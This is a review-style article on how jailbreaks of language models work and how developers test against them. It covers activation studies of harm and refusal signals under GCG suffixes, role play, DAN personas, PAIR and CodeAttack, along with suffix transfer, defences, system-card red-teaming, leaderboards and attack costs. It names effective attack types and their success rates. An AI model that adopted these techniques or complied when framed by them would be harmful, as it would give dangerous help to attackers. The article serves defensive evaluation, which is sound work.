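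The harm measurements do suggest that jailbreaks work in different ways. Most successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the instruction, but by very different amounts, and the size of the reduction did not track how often they worked. On Qwen1.5 14B, poems lowered the signal a great deal but succeeded on only 30% of requests, while a prompt that casts the model as an evil confidant lowered it less and succeeded on 97%. Ball and colleagues mainly measured this signal at the tag that ends the instruction, where later work found a signal for refusal rather than harm, so their figures probably mix the two. Averaging the signal over the whole instruction led to similar conclusions, though the reductions were generally smaller.

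### Different routes to the same answer

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals separately for three readable attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. DAN, a persona that supposedly has no rules, left the harm signal active but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as programming, suppressed both signals and left the activations much like those for a harmless prompt.

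The model complied with PAIR's prompts even though the refusal direction was active, so that direction can't be a simple switch that decides every reply. PAIR's rewriting might also have made the requests milder, in which case a weaker harm signal would be correct. But once the model started writing, its activations resembled those for ordinary harmful text, which suggests that many of the replies were harmful. Both the harm and refusal signals returned at that point, but too late to change the reply.

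In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found a pattern like DAN's. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and put both into the same role-play text. In three model families, the internal difference between the harmful and harmless versions stayed strong at the request but weakened at the template tokens where the answer begins. Reversing selected changes at those tokens restored refusal. The effects of the persona, scenario and final instructions also depended on one another, so a part with little effect alone could matter when the others were present.

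Role play may also move a model away from its usual assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to that character. In one conversation, a prompt casting Qwen 3 32B as a broker of inside information moved it far from the character, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back.

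The following table puts these results beside the one for a GCG suffix.

| Attack | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **GCG suffix** (Arditi and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Suppressed |
| **Role play** (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Mostly kept | Weakened |
| **DAN persona** (Chua and colleagues) | Kept | Suppressed |
| **PAIR** (Chua and colleagues) | Suppressed | Active |
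| **CodeAttack** (Chua and colleagues) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The gap in the first row can be partly filled by reasoning. Attention only runs forwards, so a suffix cannot alter the activations of the request in front of it. Whatever harm signal the request produces by itself must still be there, and the suffix can only stop it from reaching the tokens that follow. GCG suffixes therefore probably resemble role play more than they resemble PAIR. (The argument doesn't cover strings placed in front of the request, which could change how the model processes the request itself.)

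Chua and colleagues left GCG out because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it. But that analysis covered only one suffix on one small model, and it was done before researchers separated harm from refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined both paraphrased requests and suffixes, but GCG failed on both models in the study, so the suffixes had to come from an existing collection.

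### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

If suffixes work by suppressing refusal, those that suppress it most should work on the widest range of requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tested this with 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each request in JailbreakBench. It measured how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, and how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction and in other directions.

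The push away from refusal was the strongest predictor on three of the four models. With the other factors at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and 37 on Llama 2 7B. On Vicuna 13B, how strongly the plain request activated the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the request used for the search and the new request explained less than 5% of the variation on every model, so a suffix found for a request about fraud is not much more likely to work on other requests about fraud than on requests about other topics.

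These results are partly circular. Activation along the refusal direction reflects whether the model is about to refuse, so a suffix that lowers it will tend to succeed even if lowering it isn't the cause. The study therefore also rewarded GCG for pushing activations away from refusal during the search. At the best setting, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, which suggests that pushing away from refusal helps a little. When the reward was too large, the rate fell below 1.4%.

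The same factors predicted successful transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 3B. Too few suffixes transferred in the other direction to show any pattern. The study covers only suffixes, so it can't show whether the same measurements predict transfer for readable prompts.

### What follows for testing and defence

The two kinds of prompt seem to work in partly the same way. GCG suffixes and role play both weaken the connection between a harmful request and the tokens where refusal forms. If a model resists a thorough GCG search, that is some evidence that this connection is strong, and perhaps that role play is less likely to work too. It is much weaker evidence that the model will resist PAIR or CodeAttack, because GCG leaves the harmful request in its original words and so never tests whether the model can detect harm in a reworded or disguised request.

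Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Ben-Tov and colleagues checked their main results on models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) still studies the refusal direction in models with about 8 billion. Large closed models may process harmful requests differently, and outsiders can't examine their activations.

Defences show a similar partial overlap, even among readable attacks. Chua and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with HARC, which trains a model to activate the harm and refusal directions together. Both methods used the same harmful prompts. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench.

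| | No added defence | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR** | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, CodeAttack** | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR** | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, CodeAttack** | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |

Both defences stopped most PAIR attacks, but HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate only slightly, and refusal training seems to have increased it. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens a signal already present, and CodeAttack produces very little of either signal. They did not test HARC against GCG or against attackers who know how it works.

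Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence by weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens. This cut the success rate of a set of GCG prompts from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on general tests fell by about two percentage points or less. They tested the defence only against GCG. It might also weaken role play, which acts on the same tokens, but there is little reason to expect it to help when the request itself no longer produces a harm signal.

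*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) proposes training a model to refuse even with the refusal direction removed from its activations. This imitates the internal effect of an attack, so the training doesn't depend on collecting the right prompts. It should work better against suffixes and personas than against PAIR, because PAIR left the refusal direction active in Chua and colleagues' measurements.

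Training a model against one kind of prompt can leave it vulnerable to the other. HarmBench introduced R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG suffixes. Mura and colleagues used LatentBreak, their readable word-replacement attack, to get R2D2 to comply with a request it had refused.

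## What developers, evaluators and attackers do in practice

Developers describe much of their adversarial testing in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. Most of the attacks they describe are readable prompts written by people or language models. Unreadable optimised strings appear less often, mainly in work on prompt injection and in ready-made scanning tools.

### Which attacks testers report

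Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers several tests of the safeguards against cyber misuse. In the main internal test, Anthropic prompts a language model without safeguards to imitate a human red teamer. This attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target, learns which requests the safeguards block, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal in an isolated test environment, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the replies. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

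Anthropic also used outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got no working exploit from the model alone and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many tasks. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used Shade, an attacker trained on many strategies, including some from the company's public competitions. Shade got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

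None of these accounts mentions a search for unreadable strings, though 10a Labs' automated prompts could have included some. Anthropic has the weights of its own models and could run GCG on them, so lack of access can't explain the preference for attackers that imitate people. This work still involves optimisation. Shade is a trained system, and CyberScoop lists training AI attackers with reinforcement learning among the subjects of its interview with Matt Fredrikson, who now runs Gray Swan. Such training adjusts the model that writes the prompts, whereas GCG adjusts the prompt itself.

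OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports a test based on StrongREJECT that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests, as well as work by outside red teamers. Developers can easily run a fixed list of jailbreaks on every new model, but they can also train against it. If they do, a model's resistance to the listed jailbreaks is weaker evidence that it will resist new ones.

Google has described testing with both kinds of prompt. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* (January 2025), its security team listed attacks that a language model writes and revises, as well as a search that adds random tokens and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed. The search needs output probabilities, which Google can read from its own models.

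The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. In February 2026, AISI researchers published an optimiser called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs neither weights nor output probabilities. However, it sends many queries during its search, and the safeguards flag many of them. A provider that monitors whole accounts may therefore notice the attack, even if the finished prompt goes undetected.

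Unreadable strings are also still used in tools that anyone can run. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces developers to garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that they can use on hardware they already own. Its tests include GCG suffixes computed in advance. Sending these takes very little compute, but it tests only whether old strings transfer, and gives hardly any evidence about what a new search on the developer's own model would find.

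### What the published scores count

Outside evaluators now publish scores for many models, but in different units. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It defines this as a jailbreak that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

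Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, including role play, appeals to authority and standard encodings. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks in each set. The costs are for random search, and those for the last two models are lower limits from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

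| | Random, of 1,000 | Expert, of 500 | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

These figures describe an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks combinations at random. On Grok 4.5, 77% of an expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But success rates for the two sets followed almost the same order across domains and models, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones. The expert could not add new parts to the toolkit, so this conclusion holds only for attacks built from the existing parts.

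The $14,000 estimate covers only attacks that were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against the target, such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running such a search for so many requests would cost too much. They write that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The estimate is therefore least informative for the models that did best. The leaderboard has no data on whether someone with a good optimiser would pay more or less.

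Finding nothing in 1,000 random combinations also leaves a good deal of room. It implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations are universal jailbreaks. In a space of 100 million, that could still mean hundreds of thousands. (The calculation is rough, because the team spread its sample evenly over 23 basic strategies.)

The automated judges probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are. When checked against 600 human labels, they counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed that share of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all requests would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology, where the judges missed 33% of successes, it would score below the threshold. The true effect should be smaller, because most of the labelled sample contained equal numbers of accepted and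 rejected replies, while the judges accept most replies produced by a strong jailbreak.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's rates were 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, and Gemini 4 Neon's were 5.7% and 6.2%. The attacks come from public competitions, and the tests include both single messages and conversations. Competitors may write in plain language, encode their requests or paste in a string generated by a program, and the headline rates don't separate these methods. A model's rate could therefore halve because it resists persona prompts better, even if it is just as vulnerable to gibberish strings.

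Even within the tracker, "attempt" can mean more than one thing. For a competition in November 2026, Gray Swan counts every user message as an attempt. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved any breaks. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, which suggests that some used scripts. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on a minority of successful participants and on how many messages everyone else sent.

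The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests about the same types of harm, with refusals counting for more. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. If refusals counted twice as much as helpful answers, for example, a model that refuses 97% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 88%. A model that refuses 90% and answers 84% would get the same score, although it fails on more than three times as many harmful requests.

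Only one of the index's five evaluations is Artificial Analysis's own test of "common adversarial techniques", so the combined score can't show whether a model reliably refuses plain requests but complies with adversarial ones. "Common" refers to how often people use a technique, not whether the prompts are readable. Artificial Analysis plans to use more sophisticated techniques in later versions.

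For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters, but runs open models without separate safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker would face in each case, but it doesn't show whether a closed model would refuse without its filters.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) makes clear what kind of prompt its scores are based on. The researchers, at Scale AI, tested six models with 1,849 human-written, single-message prompts covering 20 tactics. The worst model, an open one, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The test left out multi-turn conversations, in which human red teamers have usually done best.

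### Access, cost and staff

The following table compares the resources required for prompts written by people, prompts written by an attacker model and unreadable strings found by an optimiser.

| | People | Attacker model | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Text only | Text only, with many calls | Usually weights or output probabilities, though some searches need only text |
| **Main cost** | Skilled time or prize money | Calls to both models | Computing, or very large numbers of queries |
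| **Skills** | Persuasion and knowledge of the harm | Prompt design and software | Machine learning and software |
| **Repetition** | The text is reusable, the person's choices are not | Each run writes new prompts | A new search may find a different string |
| **Likely repair** | A clearer policy or new training examples | The same, after sorting the prompts by tactic | A filter rule, or training on many strings |

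Access matters much more to outsiders than to developers. FAR.AI reached all the models on its leaderboard through commercial interfaces, so it could have used GCG only by transferring prompts optimised on an open model. A developer can run GCG directly on its own model. It can also switch off its filters and test the model without them, which an outside evaluator can't normally do unless the developer cooperates.

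A search takes more computation as the test covers more requests and models. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests and four models would take 2.16 million trials, even without optimisation. Timm and colleagues considered that prohibitive, so they screened the combinations on small samples and ran only the promising ones on the full test. GCG would add a long search for every request. Looking for one suffix that works on many requests reduces the number of searches, but a developer would still have to repeat the search after each round of training.

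Competitions pay for human effort with prizes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gray Swan offered $300,000 in October 2026 and has paid participants more than $1 million since September 2024. Neither sum includes the hours of participants who won nothing, so prize money understates the work that goes into a competition. FAR.AI's $58 also leaves out labour, because other people had already invented most of the building blocks.

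Automated red teaming still needs human experts. FAR.AI hired specialists to review the more technical half of its requests, for instance to check that each one made scientific sense and had no ordinary use. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate procedures overlap. Oathout and colleagues ask graders to assess what a user wants before they see the model's reply, since a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. Cyber experts then judge whether an agent's code is dangerous. Human reviewers are just as necessary when the prompt ends in gibberish, because the reply still has to be useful to an attacker.

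Tests with either kind of prompt can be hard to repeat. FAR.AI can send identical text to every model, but companies update hosted models and filters, so the same text may get a different reply a month later. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. For its 2026 system card, Anthropic removed two tasks from its internal test, added seven and retested the older models. Readers can therefore compare the results for the four models in that card with one another, but not with results in earlier cards.

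Outside reviewers of system cards have only the reporting to examine. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its stated aim was to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to evaluate the models.

### Rating and repairing a failure

A developer that finds several jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first, and success rate alone is a poor guide. Anthropic has drafted a severity framework that considers how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The proposal resembles CVSS, the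 scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

Readability affects two of Anthropic's four criteria. A GCG suffix is hard to obtain for someone who has to run the search, but once somebody posts it online, anyone can copy it without understanding how it works. Its severity can therefore rise sharply in a day while its success rate stays the same. A long human-written conversation is harder to reuse because the next person has to adapt it to the model's new replies.

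Severity ratings might also help with disputes about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a case from June 2026, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt soon after its launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. A common scale wouldn't settle the facts, but both sides would have to state how much harmful help the prompt obtained.

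Developers can usually find a general fix more easily when the adversarial prompt is readable. If a model gives dangerous details whenever a user claims to be an inspector, the developer can state in its policy that such claims don't change the answer, then write training examples with other professions and other requests. A single unreadable string doesn't show the developer what to vary in the examples. The developer can block that string, or reject improbable text with a perplexity filter and accept some false alarms, but neither step teaches the model to refuse.

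This contrast has limits. Developers can treat a readable jailbreak just as superficially, by blocking its exact wording. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched widely circulated prompts this way, so they wrote new versions that kept only the underlying idea. An unreadable jailbreak, meanwhile, is hard to fix mostly when the developer has only one string that nobody can interpret. An optimiser can produce thousands of strings, and a developer can train on all of them, as in HarmBench's R2D2. A developer with access to the model's activations can also look for what the strings have in common.

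Developers sometimes don't fix known failures even superficially. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Progress can also be uneven across domains. Experts built ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but they built at least as many for the newer model in each of the other four domains.

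Checking whether a fix worked is harder with unreadable strings than with readable prompts. Suppose 20 stored suffixes all fail after a model update. The training may have strengthened refusal, or it may have changed the weights just enough to break strings that GCG had tuned to the old weights. A new search with the same budget can distinguish these explanations. Readable prompts are less closely tied to particular weights, so retesting them is more informative, but the developer still needs new wordings to check that the model has learned more than the old examples.

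### The case for simple attacks

Microsoft's red team argues for concentrating on readable prompts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations. One of the paper's eight lessons is that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients. Gradient methods need computing power and access to the model, and the team found that simple techniques often work as well or better. It recommends putting simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them.

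They also recommend attacking the whole system instead of the model alone. A product whose model has good refusal training can still expose private data through a badly designed connection to another program. Testing only suffixes would miss this.

The report is evidence of what experienced testers found useful, but it doesn't give success rates for GCG and simple prompts on the same products with equal effort. The testers also couldn't use gradients on many of the products, so they had little chance to learn how well gradient-based attacks would have worked.

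In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared online over one year. The prompts typically used personas and other readable instructions. Five of them succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these five had been online for more than 240 days. Those models are obsolete, but the study shows that users improved prompts together, without gradients, and that a publicly known attack could keep working for months.

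*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao et al., 2024) examined conversations between users and chatbots rather than published prompts, and identified about 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics. Ordinary users evidently produce far more variety than a short list of famous jailbreaks contains, and red teams can combine these tactics into new tests.

Simple attacks also still work on some recent models. Low-skill attackers in *Security Stress Test* succeeded 98–100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find the parts of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. When an easy method already works on nearly every request, an optimiser can barely raise the success rate, so the developer should fix the weaknesses to readable prompts first.

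### The case for optimised attacks

Evidence from real users has a serious gap, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed or published. Suppose 10% of attacks use optimised strings, and a collection captures half of the readable attacks but only 5% of the optimised ones. For every 1,000 attacks, it would contain 450 readable ones and five optimised ones. Optimised strings would make up about 1% of the collection, a tenth of their real share.

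The bias could also favour gibberish, which stands out in a provider's logs. A company that filters by perplexity might record more of it than of well-written deception. But the public collections rely on different signals, and they can't establish that optimised attacks are rare. Shen and colleagues searched places where people share prompts, and someone who has paid to run a successful optimisation may prefer to keep the result private. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to name the tactics in each conversation, which favours tactics that can be described in words.

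Open weights let far more people optimise jailbreaks, because an attacker can run GCG on an open-weight model without a provider's permission or knowledge. However, AISI notes that the leading open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability.

Someone who has a model's weights seldom needs to jailbreak it, since they can retrain it or remove its refusal direction. Suffixes optimised on open-weight models have transferred poorly to recent closed models. The more serious possibility is a search that works directly on the closed system, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking does. Providers can respond with account monitoring and limits on repeated flagged requests, but these defences would do nothing against a suffix found in private.

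How much of this testing a developer needs depends on what it claims about its model. To support a claim that casual users rarely get harmful answers, it can test only plain requests and common readable attacks, but it still has to say which version it tested. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests with no added attack, 94.67% of replies were harmless without a system prompt, and 99.53% were harmless on its own website with one.

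A claim that safeguards will stop a capable and well-funded adversary needs a worst-case test, in which the attacker can use the best available method and adapt it. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to show that weaker tests can be badly misleading. For a closed product, such a worst-case test should include black-box optimisation, human experts and trained attacker models. The developer should also run gradient-based searches using its own model's weights, because an attacker might steal them or find a close substitute.

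An attacker who can optimise jailbreak prompts may also supply them to others. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Such a person is unlikely to run an optimisation search, but could paste in a string that an expert had found. So even a developer that worries most about unskilled users has a reason to test against optimised prompts, especially ones that work on many requests and keep working after publication.
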